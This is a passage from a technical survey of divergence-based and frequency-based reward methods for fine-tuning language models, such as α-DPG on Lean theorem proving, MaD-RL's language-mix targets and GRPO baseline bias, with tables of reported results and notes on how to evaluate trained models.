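| Total variation | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.135 | 0.125 | 0.215 |

A ranks best under forward KL and total variation because it splits its correct answers evenly, although it is often wrong. B ranks narrowly best under JS. As α rises, accuracy counts for more, and at α = 0.99 B and C score almost the same even though C hardly ever gives the first answer.

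Kruszewski and colleagues explain this by splitting the divergence in two. If ρ is the policy's share of correct answers and π⁺ is the policy restricted to them, then

D_α(π‖p) = (1 − ρ^α)/(α(1 − α)) + ρ^α D_α(π⁺‖p)

The first term measures the probability lost to incorrect answers, and the second measures how badly the remaining probability is divided among the correct ones. The first term grows without limit as α approaches 1, while the second stays finite. For B, the first term is 0.11 out of a total of 0.57 as α approaches 0, and 10.0 out of 10.3 at α = 0.99.

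### Results on Lean proofs

Kruszewski and colleagues tested the method on DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a model with 7 billion parameters that writes proofs in Lean. They took 10,000 problems known to be solvable and held out 200 for testing. Each of the 200 training steps used 512 proofs of up to 1,024 tokens, four for each of 128 problems. They also used each problem's four proofs to estimate its Z, with the floor of 0.0001 described earlier.

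They then sampled 256 proofs for each test problem. Pass@1, the chance that a single proof is correct, measures precision. Pass@256, the share of problems with at least one correct proof among the 256, measures coverage. The baselines are GRPO without a KL penalty, three other algorithms that maximise reward (ReMax, RLOO and GPG), and three versions of GRPO designed to preserve variety.

| Method | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@256 (%) |
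|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.3 | 86.5 |
| GRPO | 70.0 | 81.0 |
| ReMax | 69.5 | 84.5 |
| RLOO | 70.5 | 81.5 |
| GPG | 71.8 | 81.0 |
| GRPO, strong KL penalty (β = 0.1) | 60.7 | 87.0 |
| GRPO, bonus for unlikely correct proofs | 67.7 | 86.0 |
| GRPO, rewarding pass@k | 55.9 | 87.5 |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8 | 88.0 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0 | 88.5 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.5 | 62.8 | 86.5 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.75 | 64.8 | 86.5 |
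| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0 | 86.0 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.95 | 68.6 | 84.5 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.96 | 69.6 | 86.0 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.97 | 70.3 | 81.5 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.98 | 69.8 | 83.5 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.99 | 70.6 | 82.5 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.995 | 72.0 | 82.5 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.997 | 72.2 | 83.5 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7 | 81.5 |

Raising α increases precision but reduces coverage. Between α = 0.25 and α = 0.999, pass@1 rises by 9.7 points and pass@256 falls by 7. The policies trained with low α also used a wider variety of lemmas and proof steps, whereas on one problem the GRPO policy wrote the same proof in all 16 attempts. Training with GRPO or with α = 0.999 made many problems of medium difficulty easy, but the resulting policies no longer solved some hard problems that the base model could occasionally solve.

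The evidence that α-DPG has the best coverage is weaker than the evidence for the trade-off. Each test problem is worth 0.5 points, so the two-point lead of α = 0.25 over the base model is only four problems. Kruszewski and colleagues report that three problems became unsolvable at this setting, so seven must have become solvable. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as seven to three would occur about a third of the time. Pass@256 also drops by 4.5 points between α = 0.96 and α = 0.97 and then partly recovers, which looks like noise between runs. The 15-problem gap between α = 0.25 and GRPO is harder to attribute to chance.

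Other methods came close to several α-DPG results. GRPO with the strong KL penalty was within 1.3 points of α = 0.25 on pass@1 and within three problems on pass@256. GRPO with a bonus for unlikely proofs roughly matched α = 0.9. Dymetman, a co-author of the Lean study, argues that measures aimed directly at the filtered target avoid the collapse that a small β encourages, because they reward coverage. The results fit that argument, but they also suggest a trainer can keep most of the coverage by using a larger β. In practice, α-DPG has the advantage of covering the whole range with a single setting, α.

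It is also unclear how much the different optima contribute. The filtered target is 100% correct for every α, yet the trained policies solve new problems in only 62% to 72% of attempts, so differences in how training proceeds could matter as much as the different optima. Kruszewski and colleagues suggest testing this by raising α gradually during training. If the final policy keeps more coverage than one trained at a high α from the start, then the course of training affects the result.

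They also acknowledge that the evidence comes from one task and one base model, and that without the cap, training is unstable for α of about 0.5 or less. The need for a cap is puzzling, because if the estimate of Z is a plain average over the same four proofs, p/π can't exceed 4 for the policy that generated them, and a cap of 10 would never apply. The cap could matter if the policy changes between sampling and updating, or if Z is estimated from other samples.

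Li and colleagues provide indirect evidence from mathematics and database queries, using Llama and Qwen models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. They use forward KL or JS to penalise departures from the initial model, not as a distance to a target. The penalty applies only to problems that the initial model almost always solves. On harder problems, training maximises reward alone. They report better pass@1 and pass@k than GRPO. Models trained with a reverse-KL penalty or none could solve only about 85% of the problems they had solved before. But splitting the problems into easy and hard is also a change from GRPO, so the comparison with GRPO doesn't isolate the effect of the divergence.

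### Which measure for which target

For a filtered target, the choice depends on how people will use the model. If a checker can test many attempts, as in theorem proving, a low α such as 0.25 is a good starting point. If users see only one answer, coverage matters little, and a high α or ordinary reward maximisation is simpler and about as accurate. If the base model passes the test often enough to supply plenty of examples, it makes sense to try supervised training on its passing outputs first.

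For target proportions, forward KL has the right optimum even when the policy writes some categories badly, whereas reverse KL shifts probability away from those categories. Forward KL works best with fixed weights on samples from the base model. If the feature is too rare for that and texts must come from the policy, JS is safer, but the trainer should measure the final proportions, because JS doesn't guarantee them when the policy writes some categories badly. Divergences between category frequencies, the subject of the next section, avoid much of the noise by ignoring the probabilities of individual texts.

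Reverse KL is convenient for a reward-tilted target because standard reinforcement learning software already minimises it and doesn't need an accurate estimate of Z. JS is worth the extra work when variety matters. Total variation is hard to recommend for any of these targets because its pseudo-reward keeps the same magnitude however close the policy gets to the target.

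## Rewarding the gap between observed and desired frequencies

The targets so far give a probability to every text, but the trainer may care about only one attribute, such as the language of a solution. A trainer can instead set the desired shares for that attribute and compare them with the shares in the model's output. The task reward and a KL penalty then shape the rest of the text. MaD-RL, which Kulkarni and colleagues at Meta published in September 2026, works this way. It requires a classifier that puts every output into exactly one category, but it doesn't require the probability of a whole text under the target.

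### From a divergence to a reward

Let c(x) be the category of text x, s_k the policy's share of category k, and t_k the desired share. The policy's share is the total probability of the texts in the category, so the identity behind REINFORCE gives its gradient:

∇s_k = E_π[1{c(x) = k} ∇log π(x)]

Here 1{·} is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Let D measure the mismatch between the two sets of shares. By the chain rule,

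∇D = Σ_k (∂D/∂s_k) ∇s_k

= E_π[(∂D/∂s_k at k = c(x)) ∇log π(x)]

To reduce D, the trainer gives each text the reward −∂D/∂s_k for its category. Adding the same constant to every category's reward leaves the average gradient unchanged, so Kulkarni and colleagues choose one that makes every reward zero when the shares match their targets.

For the squared error, ½Σ(s_k − t_k)², the derivative is s_k − t_k, so the reward is t_k − s_k. For the forward KL, Σ t_k ln(t_k/s_k), the derivative is −t_k/s_k, so the reward is t_k/s_k − 1 after the shift. The table gives all four rewards, with values for a category whose desired share is 20%.

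| Measure | Reward | Share 2% | Share 10% | Share 20% | Share 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | t − s | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0 | −0.30 |
| Forward KL | t/s − 1 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 0 | −0.60 |
| Reverse KL | ln(t/s) | 2.30 | 0.69 | 0 | −0.92 |
| Jensen–Shannon | ½ ln((1 + t/s)/2) | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0 | −0.18 |

The last three formulas are the pseudo-rewards of f-DPG with shares in place of text probabilities. Using shares removes much of the noise, because a ratio of two shares doesn't depend on the length of the texts.

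Squared error is the oldest of the four in this setting. *Group-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (Anschel, Shoshan and colleagues, 2025) introduced GAPO, which trains a model to spread its answers evenly over the valid options. Kulkarni and colleagues show that with K categories and only valid outputs, GAPO's reward is 1/K minus s_k, the observed share of the output's category, apart from a constant. This is the squared-error reward with a uniform target, and replacing 1/K with t_k extends it to any other target. The derivative of the entropy leads to a different reward, −ln s_k, which is the reverse-KL reward for a uniform target, although Anschel, Shoshan and colleagues had related GAPO's reward to maximising entropy. Both objectives are highest for an even split, but their rewards differ in how strongly they correct rare categories.

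All texts in the same category get the same frequency reward. If the trainer adds a KL penalty of strength β and no task reward, the optimal policy is proportional to a(x) exp(R_k/β), where R_k is the frequency reward of the text's category at the optimum. The optimal policy therefore keeps the base model's relative probabilities within each category, as the moment-constrained target does.

The optimal shares fall short of the desired ones because the frequency reward is zero at the desired shares and the penalty is not. In the biography example, with a base rate of 7.4%, a desired share of 50% and β = 0.04, the optimum is 47.6% women with either KL reward, 45.3% with squared error and about 41% with Jensen–Shannon. A smaller β or a larger weight on the frequency reward narrows the gap.

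### A group of sixteen outputs

The policy's true category frequencies are unknown during training, so MaD-RL estimates them by counting the outputs in each category within a rollout group. Suppose the target is an even split among five categories, and a group of 16 outputs has 8, 4, 2, 2 and 0 in the five categories. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean reward from each output's reward.

| Category | Count | Observed share | Squared error | After subtracting the mean | Forward KL | After subtracting the mean |
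|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 50% | −0.30 | −0.16 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| B | 4 | 25% | −0.05 | +0.09 | −0.2 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 12.5% | +0.075 | +0.22 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| D | 2 | 12.5% | +0.075 | +0.22 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| E | 0 | 0% | none | none | none | none |

Category B is already too common, yet its squared-error reward becomes positive after subtracting the mean. Half the outputs are in A, whose reward of −0.30 lowers the mean to −0.144, below B's reward. Increasing B is correct at the current shares, because if B gains one percentage point and the other categories shrink in proportion to their size, A loses two thirds of a point and the total squared error falls. Once A has shrunk to about the size of B, B's reward drops below the mean and training reduces B as well.

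Category E gets no reward because none of the sampled outputs belong to it. If one did, the squared-error formula would give it +0.2 and the forward KL would give it an infinite reward. Subtracting the mean also removes an indirect benefit to E. The raw squared-error rewards add up to −2.3, so an update with them would, on balance, make the sampled outputs less likely and everything else, including E, more likely. After the subtraction, the rewards add up to zero, and E can gain only from the probability that A loses.

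### When the baseline depends on the group

With ordinary rewards, an output doesn't affect the leave-one-out mean used as its baseline, but with frequency rewards it does. One more output in category A raises A's observed share and so lowers the reward of every other output in A. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that this lowers that output's baseline, so it gets credit for reducing the others' rewards.

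For the squared-error reward we can calculate where training settles, if GRPO subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Let G be the group size. Since each output is part of its own count, the average observed share for an output in category k is 1/G + (1 − 1/G)s_k. The group mean then adds back s_k/G. Apart from constants, the average update uses

t_k − (1 − 2/G) s_k

in place of t_k − s_k. The shares stop changing when this expression is equal for all the categories in use, so the differences between their shares come out too large by a factor of G/(G − 2). For a target of 70% and 30%:

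| Group size | Final shares |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100% and 0% |
| 4 | 90% and 10% |
| 8 | 77% and 23% |
| 16 | 73% and 27% |
| 32 | 71% and 29% |

For groups larger than two, a trainer can correct this by multiplying the observed share by G/(G − 2), where G is the group size, before subtracting it from the desired share. With two outputs, the frequency term cancels completely, so no multiplier can restore it.

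This calculation also bears on a dispute about GAPO. Anschel and colleagues argued that its gradient is unbiased because the reward formula doesn't contain the policy's parameters. Gao and colleagues correctly reply that the reward still depends on the sampled group, which makes the gradient biased. But a uniform target has no differences between shares for the bias to exaggerate, so in groups larger than two the bias only weakens GAPO's correction. The same is true of the squared-error runs in MaD-RL, whose targets are even across all the categories they include, so those runs could not have revealed the exaggeration.

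Gao and colleagues propose Team-GRPO, which credits each output with G times the change it makes to the group's mean reward. They tested it on GlobalOpinionQA with Qwen3.5-9B. The model answered each question with one letter, as if it were a randomly chosen adult from a given country, and the target was that country's distribution of answers. The table gives the squared error on 510 held-out questions. Before fine-tuning, the model's error was 0.197.

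| Method | 2 answers per question | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.491 | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| Centred witness | 0.491 | 0.096 | 0.073 |
| Team-GRPO | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.077 |

With two answers per question, GRPO collapsed onto the majority answer, as the theory predicts. Its poor results with larger groups are less relevant to MaD-RL than they look, because the reward didn't suit GRPO. Gao and colleagues rewarded each answer in category k with 2t_k minus the share of the other answers in that category. The factor of 2 makes sense only for a method that also credits each answer with its effect on the others, which GRPO doesn't do.

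The centred witness, from *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026), is the method most similar to MaD-RL's squared-error reward. It takes t_k minus the share among the other answers, then subtracts the group mean. With eight answers, it did as well as Team-GRPO. The bias is therefore serious in groups of two to four and minor in groups of 16.

### Estimating a curved reward from a small group

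The KL and Jensen–Shannon rewards have a further problem because they aren't linear in the share. An output's category always has at least one member in the group, so in a group of 16 its observed share is never below 6.25%. Suppose the true share is 2% and the desired share is 20%. The exact ratio t/s is 10, but the average ratio for an output in this category is

(t/s)(1 − (1 − s)¹⁶) ≈ 2.8

The expression in brackets is the chance that the category appears in the group, here 28%. Forward KL is supposed to give a rare category the strongest push, but in a small group it delivers only that fraction of the intended push. The reverse-KL reward shrinks in the same way, averaging 0.97 when it should be 2.30.

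Mohri and several co-authors have studied such rewards in two papers. One of them, *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (Mohri, Schneider and Wu, 2026), sets up a game between the policy and an auxiliary distribution q over answers, which maximises the objective that the policy minimises. For a fixed q, the policy's best response is proportional to a(x) q(c(x)), and ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward log q and a KL penalty can approximate it. The paper proves that at equilibrium the policy solves the original problem, whether the goal is variety, agreement or a limit on the shares.

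In the biography example, the base model writes about women 7.4% of the time. If half of the biographies must be about women and the policy should otherwise stay as close as possible to the base model, q must be 92.6% women and 7.4% men, because multiplying the base model's frequencies by q then gives both groups equal weight (0.074 × 0.926 = 0.926 × 0.074). This makes q a correction to the base model, not the desired mix, and its odds of 12.5 to 1 equal the weight exp(λ) from the moment-constrained target. When the goal is variety, q favours underrepresented answers, which justifies the common practice of rewarding answers in inverse proportion to their frequency. The paper's language-model experiments train for consistent answers, so they don't test whether the game can produce set proportions.

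To use the game, a trainer has to estimate log q from counts in a group of K outputs. Mohri, Schneider and Zhong (2026) analyse the resulting error in *Generalized Distributional Alignment Games for Unbiased Answer-Level Fine-Tuning*. Because the logarithm curves downwards, the average logarithm of a noisy share is lower than the logarithm of the true share s, by approximately (1 − s)/(2Ks). For K = 16, the error is 0.03 at a share of 50% and 0.28 at a share of 10%. When the reward is the logarithm, this error penalises rare answers, and the reward is undefined for an answer with a count of zero.

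One remedy is to change the divergence. If the reward is a polynomial in the share, of degree no higher than K, there is an exact unbiased estimator. For s², an answer that appears X times gets the estimate

X(X − 1)/(K(K − 1))

With K = 16 and X = 2, this is 0.008, while squaring the observed share gives 0.016. The squared error is the simplest member of this family, and its reward is linear.

No exact estimator exists for the KL rewards because they depend on the logarithm of the true share, whereas the average of any function of a count is a polynomial in that share. Mohri and colleagues prove that the worst error, weighted by the share, cannot shrink faster than 1/K². The plain logarithm of the observed share has an error that shrinks only as 1/K. They construct an estimator that achieves the 1/K² rate by solving an optimisation problem once for each group size. The solution is a table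 with one value per possible count (17 values for a group of 16), which the training software looks up instead of computing a logarithm.

Two simpler fixes are inadequate. Adding a small constant to every count avoids the logarithm of zero but reintroduces an error of order 1/K. Subtracting the approximate error from each estimate works for common answers but fails for answers that appear about once per group, where the correction is most needed.

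These theorems come without training runs, and their formulas assume that the count comes from a group that excludes the output being rewarded. In the published algorithm, each output is included in its own count, so X is always at least 1 and even the "unbiased" estimates are slightly biased. Counting only the other outputs corrects the polynomial rewards. For s², the estimate becomes (X − 1)(X − 2)/((K − 1)(K − 2)). The 1/K² limit for KL still holds because the corrected average is also a polynomial, but the best table would have different entries. A trainer would also need a baseline from other prompts, for the reason Gao and colleagues give.

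### How well MaD-RL matched its targets

Kulkarni and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Instruct towards two target distributions. One was an even split among five categories. The other, the peaked target, assigned a third to each of three categories and zero to the other two.

The first task tested only how well the model matched the target distribution. Each prompt listed five options in random order, such as the five oceans, and the model had to name one. Every listed option was a correct answer. Each group had 32 outputs. The peaked target excluded the two options that come first in the alphabet. For topics absent from training, the table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the target, in nats, and the share of answers outside the list.

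| Reward | Even target: divergence | Even target: invalid answers | Peaked target: divergence | Peaked target: invalid answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.090 | 0.7% | 0.200 | 0.8% |
| Forward KL | 0.047 | 1.9% | 0.147 | 3.1% |
| Reverse KL | 0.050 | 1.4% | 0.185 | 4.0% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.072 | 0.6% | 0.191 | 1.0% |

Forward KL fitted best and squared error worst. The ranking hardly changed when Kulkarni and colleagues scored the models with the other three measures. The peaked target was difficult mainly because the model had to apply the alphabetical rule to new topics. On the training topics, forward KL reached a divergence of 0.020. When the prompts did not list the options, the divergence more than doubled, and at least 9.8% of answers were invalid under every reward.

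The KL runs may have produced more invalid answers because their rewards are larger. For the same gap from an even target, the reward under either KL divergence is about five times as large as under squared error, while the reward under Jensen–Shannon is only 1.25 times as large. The penalty for an invalid answer is fixed, so it is smaller relative to the reward in the KL runs.

The other experiments used groups of 16 and combined the frequency reward with a reward for correctness. The categories were five human languages for the mathematics problems in GSM8K (grade-school level) and MATH (harder), and five programming languages for the competition problems in CodeContests. The peaked target excluded English and Chinese in mathematics, and Python and C++ in programming.

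The original model wrote nearly everything in English or Python, so Kulkarni and colleagues first fine-tuned it on correct solutions in all five languages until it used them about equally. They then varied the weight of the frequency reward between 10% and 45%. In the table below, the divergences are medians over twelve runs, and the accuracies for the frequency rewards are given as ranges of the medians across the four rewards.

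| Dataset | Main language after correctness-only training | Divergence from peaked target, squared error | Divergence from peaked target, reverse KL | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, with frequency reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Chinese | 0.022 | 0.006 | 86.7% | 80.2–84.0% |
| MATH | Spanish | 0.029 | 0.007 | 46.7% | 38.1–45.4% |
| CodeContests | Python | 0.095 | 0.006 | 37.9% | 31.7–35.2% |

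If the three wanted programming languages are equally common, a divergence of 0.095 means that about 25% of the programs are still in Python or C++, and a divergence of 0.006 means that less than 2% are. In mathematics, all four rewards came close to the even target, with median divergences below 0.008. The differences between them on MATH are too small to interpret.

Runs trained on correctness alone started from the same nearly even mix of languages but moved away from it on all three datasets. The main language at the end differed between the two mathematics datasets, and in neither case was it the one the original model had preferred. This is consistent with Lochab and colleagues' explanation that training amplifies small chance differences in sampling, though some languages may also suit some problems better. Every run with an even target stayed closer to that target than the best correctness-only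 run did.

Reverse KL had the lowest median divergence in five of the six combinations of dataset and target. Kulkarni and colleagues can't explain why it overtook forward KL when correctness was added to the reward. This lead isn't a strong reason to prefer reverse KL, because changing the weight of the frequency reward affected the divergence about as much as changing the measure did. With the weight at 45%, the average divergence from the peaked programming target was 0.004 for reverse KL and 0.006 for forward KL.

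The evidence that squared error works less well is stronger. Its rewards are smaller, so at equal weights they count for less against correctness. But squared error at a weight of 45% still fitted the target worse than forward KL at 10% in five of the six combinations. At those weights, a given gap from the target counts for more relative to correctness under squared error, so the shape of the reward is a likelier explanation than its size. As a category with a desired share of 20% becomes rarer, its squared-error reward never exceeds 0.2, while the KL rewards keep growing until the group size limits them.

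### What the frequencies cost in accuracy

Median accuracy was 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points lower than with correctness-only training. The target itself causes part of this drop. Before reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model solved 46.5% of the problems it attempted in C++, 29.5% in JavaScript and 15.1% in Go. Any reward that trains toward a target excluding Python and C++ will move probability to languages in which the model programs less well.

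Training also changed the accuracy within each language. Across the rewards and targets, accuracy in Go rose to between 16.5% and 21.0%, while accuracy in C++ fell to between 35.2% and 43.8%. In GSM8K, accuracy in Hindi rose from 60.5% to at least 65.9%. But these figures don't measure skill alone, since the problems answered in each language also vary by model. A model that uses Hindi only for easy problems will have high accuracy in Hindi even if it is no better at the language. Assigning languages to problems at random would separate the effect of skill from the effect of problem difficulty.

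Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that all four rewards give similar accuracy, so squared error's poorer fit to the target does not improve accuracy. But they also report that squared error kept a higher accuracy than the others on the peaked target. We would expect this if the models trained with squared error kept using the excluded languages, which are among the model's strongest. A fair comparison of accuracy requires models that fit the target equally well.

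Median accuracy ranged from 0.2 points below the fine-tuned starting model to 10.4 points above it. A trainer who needs the target mix can therefore usually get it and still improve on the starting model. For someone who only wants correct answers, these experiments give no reason to add a frequency reward. Kulkarni and colleagues expect more variety to help exploration in larger models and datasets, but they haven't tested this.

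### Categories that vanish

In some runs, a language that should have made up a fifth or a third of the outputs fell below 2%. Recovery is then difficult because a group of 16 outputs often contains no example of that language. The chance of this is 72% when the language's share is 2%, and 98% when it is 0.1%. Rare categories receive the strongest correction, but only when the group includes one of their outputs.

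The training signal disappears once every output in a group has the same category. With an even target of 0.2 per language, 16 English solutions each get a squared-error reward of 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. The group mean is also −0.8, so the difference is zero. A baseline computed from other prompts would keep the difference negative and make English less likely, but only while those prompts still produce a mix of languages. If every group is entirely English, that baseline is also −0.8 and the difference is zero again.

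It is therefore easier to keep a category from disappearing than to restore it. Kulkarni and colleagues chose the starting model for its coverage of all five languages, because the most accurate checkpoint answered everything in its strongest language. They also penalised divergence from this starting model throughout training, but some categories still disappeared. Larger groups would reveal a shrinking category sooner but require more sampling. Because average results can look good while one category disappears, a trainer should monitor each category's share separately and return to an earlier checkpoint when a share falls close to 1/G.

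Adding the frequency reward to correctness gives every output feedback on frequency. Kulkarni and colleagues also tested multiplying the two, so that only correct outputs get this feedback. Multiplying prevents a wrong answer from earning a reward for being in a rare language. But if the model is weak in that language, most of its outputs in it are wrong and get no frequency feedback. The additive version matched all three peaked targets and the uniform programming target more closely.

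### Learning the mix from reference text

Comparing observed and desired frequencies requires a fixed list of categories and a desired share for each. *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (Jiang, Keleg and colleagues, 2026) also aims for a set mixture of attributes across repeated outputs, but doesn't rely on group frequencies. Kulkarni and colleagues describe its method as combining calibrated steering tokens with preference optimisation.

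Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, do without categories altogether. Their energy-based fine-tuning takes the desired averages from reference text. A frozen copy of the model converts each completion into a long list of numbers, using its internal activations at a quarter, half and three quarters of its depth. Training then reduces the squared distance between the average list for the model's completions and the list for the reference completion. If φ(x) is the list for completion x and y is the reference, the reward is

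2 φ(x)·φ(y) − 2 × (average of φ(x)·φ(x′) over the model's other completions x′)

The first term favours completions that resemble the reference, and the second penalises those that resemble the model's other completions. If φ(x) contains a 1 for the category of x and a 0 for every other category, the average reward over references becomes 2(t_k − s_k). The squared-error reward of GAPO and MaD-RL is therefore a special case of this reward. Jelassi and colleagues leave each completion out of its own comparison and adjust the baseline because each reward already depends on the other completions. With a KL penalty, the optimum has the same exponential form as the moment-constrained target.

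They tested the method mainly on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 100,000 programming problems with solutions. The validation loss in the table measures how badly the model predicts reference solutions.

| Training | Solved with the most likely answer | Solved within 16 samples | Validation loss | Feature mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4% | 71.5% | 0.338 | 0.361 |
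| Supervised fine-tuning | 48.3% | 72.8% | 0.289 | 0.315 |
| Reinforcement learning on correctness | 53.5% | 75.2% | 0.774 | 0.442 |
| Energy-based fine-tuning | 54.8% | 77.1% | 0.207 | 0.258 |

Feature matching equalled correctness training without running any tests on the generated programs, and it didn't push the model away from the reference text. It achieved a lower validation loss than supervised training, which minimises that loss directly. Jelassi and colleagues suggest that their normalised features approximate the same objective at the level of whole sequences. Feature matching did not always outperform correctness training, however. With a single random sample per problem, a model that had supervised training before reinforcement learning solved 52.9% of problems, compared with 51.0% for feature matching.

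The method is slower per update than supervised training, and the experiments used models of at most 7 billion parameters and training completions of only 8 tokens. It also reproduces the proportions in its reference set, so a trainer who wants half of the biographies to be about women would first have to rebalance that set. The features may also represent gender only weakly, because the activations encode many other properties. When the trainer can name the categories, counting how often each one appears gives more direct control.

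## Checking the trained model and closing the remaining gap

Training seldom brings the policy all the way to the proportions the trainer asked for. Khalifa and colleagues ran six debiasing experiments on their biography model in 2020, and most ended well short:

| Experiment | Feature | Desired | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender only | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 36.7% |
| Four professions at once | Art | 40% | 10.9% | 31.6% |
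| | Science | 40% | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| | Business | 10% | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| | Sports | 10% | 19.5% | 11.9% |
| All sports, half women | Sports | 100% | 17.5% | 92.9% |
| | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 31.9% |
| All art, half women | Art | 100% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 36.6% |
| All business, half women | Business | 100% | 10.1% | 82.4% |
| | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 37.7% |
| All science, half women | Science | 100% | 1.2% | 74.7% |
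| | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 28.8% |

(The paper's running text gives the first result as 35.6%.) Elsahar and colleagues say the mixed experiments almost satisfied both kinds of constraint. That is fair for sports biographies but generous for the share of women, which never passed 38%. Science, the rarest profession, fell furthest short.

### Is the target wrong, or the policy?

The shortfall has two parts:

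desired average − policy's average = (desired average − target's average) + (target's average − policy's average)

The first part comes from a badly estimated λ. More training can't reduce it, so the trainer has to fit λ again with more samples or a tighter tolerance. The second part comes from a policy that hasn't reached its target, and can be reduced by longer training, larger batches or a correction during sampling.

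To separate them, we draw a fresh sample from the base model and compute the weighted average of the feature, as in the search for λ. Reusing the original sample would hide the sampling error, because the search chose λ to make the weighted averages match their targets on that sample.

For the scientists, the target distribution was 49.5% women, so it accounts for only half a point of the 21-point shortfall. In the experiment with four professions, science fell 20 points short. The tolerance on λ allows a gap of at most 10 points for any one feature, so the policy probably accounts for at least half of that shortfall.

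The gender-only experiment is less clear. An exact 50% target is 0.65 nats from the base model, but Korbak and colleagues reported only 0.39 nats when they repeated the task in 2022. A target with about 39% women would give that figure, and a search for λ that stopped at the edge of the tolerance would produce a target close to that. If the 2020 target was similar, the policy missed it by two or three percentage points, and the error in λ caused most of the shortfall from 50%. This is only a suspicion, because *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs* describes the errors it found in λ as small.

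### Measuring the distance to the target

The forward KL includes a term for the shares and a term for the mismatch within each category, so the shares alone give a lower bound. A policy with 36.7% women is at least

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.367) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.633) ≈ 0.037 nats

from an exact 50% target. This is small, but the bound ignores everything except gender. In the 2022 runs on the same task, the full KL was 0.33 at best.

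To estimate the full KL, we can sample N texts from the policy and give each the weight w = P(x)/π(x):

Ẑ = (1/N) Σ w

KL(p‖π) ≈ (1/N) Σ (w/Ẑ) log(w/Ẑ)

This is the estimator from KL-adaptive DPG, with the policy as its own proposal. It has a serious blind spot, because a text that the policy never writes never enters the sum. Suppose 10% of the target's probability belongs to biographies of women athletes, and the policy writes one only once in a million texts. Suppose too that it matches the target's proportions perfectly everywhere else. The true KL is

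0.1 × ln(0.1/0.000001) + 0.9 × ln(0.9) ≈ 1.06 nats

But there is a 99% chance that 10,000 samples from the policy contain no woman athlete. In that case, all the weights are equal and the estimated KL is zero.

The missing biographies make Ẑ 10% too low. A trainer can detect this by also estimating Z from base-model samples. If the two estimates disagree, the KL estimate is unreliable.

A better estimate uses texts that don't come from the policy. We sample from the base model, give each text a weight v(x) proportional to exp(λ·φ(x)), scaled so that the weights add up to 1, and compute

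KL(p‖π) ≈ Σ v(x) log(a(x)/π(x)) + λ·μ̂ − log Ẑ

Here μ̂ is the weighted average of the features, and Ẑ is the plain average of exp(λ·φ(x)). The women athletes make up about 1.5% of the base model's output, so a sample of 10,000 contains about 150 of them. Each has a very large log(a(x)/π(x)), which reveals the problem.

*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) used this approach for filtered targets. The researchers drew about a million texts from each base model and kept those that passed the test, which left 2,300 in one experiment and 5,000 in the other. The method requires drawing many texts when the property is rare, but the trainer can reuse the same sample to check every version of the policy.

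### Averages, drift and variety

Every reported share needs an error bar. For a share s measured on N independent samples, the 95% margin is about 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/N). Near 50%, 1,000 samples give a margin of ±3 percentage points, and a margin of ±1 point takes about 9,600. So a difference such as 35.6% versus 36.7% means little unless the samples are large. These margins leave out variation between training runs, which can only be measured by repeating the training with different random seeds. A category that never appears in 1,000 samples could still have a share of up to 0.3%.

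The KL from the base model is the easiest divergence to measure. It is the average of log(π(x)/a(x)) over the policy's own samples, and it requires neither Z nor importance weights. It is hard to interpret without a reference value, but the Pythagorean identity supplies one. A policy with 36.7% women must be at least

0.367 × ln(0.367/0.074) + 0.633 × ln(0.633/0.926) ≈ 0.35 nats

from the base model. If the measured value is 2 nats, the other 1.65 come from changes that the gender balance didn't require.

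Variety has to be measured across samples. Khalifa and colleagues report the proportion of distinct words within each text, but a model that writes one good sentence 10,000 times scores well on that measure. They therefore also use Self-BLEU, which measures how much each text overlaps with the others in the sample. The model's score should be compared with the score for texts from the target, because some loss of variety is unavoidable when every text must contain the same word. Computing the score separately for each category also helps, because a combined score might not show that a model writes varied biographies of men but repetitive ones of women.

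### Errors in the feature

All these measurements depend on a detector that decides which texts have the property. Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of women's biographies (its sensitivity) and correctly rejects 95% of men's (its specificity). If the true share of women is s, the classifier reports

r = 0.90 × s + 0.05 × (1 − s), so s = (r − 0.05)/0.85

A reported rate of 50% therefore corrects to 53%, and a reported 7.4% corrects to only 2.8%. At low rates, small changes in specificity change the corrected rate a lot. The same 7.4% would correct to 1.7% with a specificity of 94%, and to 4.0% with 96%.

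The correction also assumes that the classifier makes errors at the same rates after training, which is unlikely if the trainer used that classifier to define the target. Before training, the classifier flags 7.4% of biographies as women's, but only 2.5% are about women and the other 4.9% are about men. The target multiplies the probability of every flagged text by the same factor, including the men's biographies. When half of the output is flagged, only about 17% of all output is about women, while the formula would give 53%.

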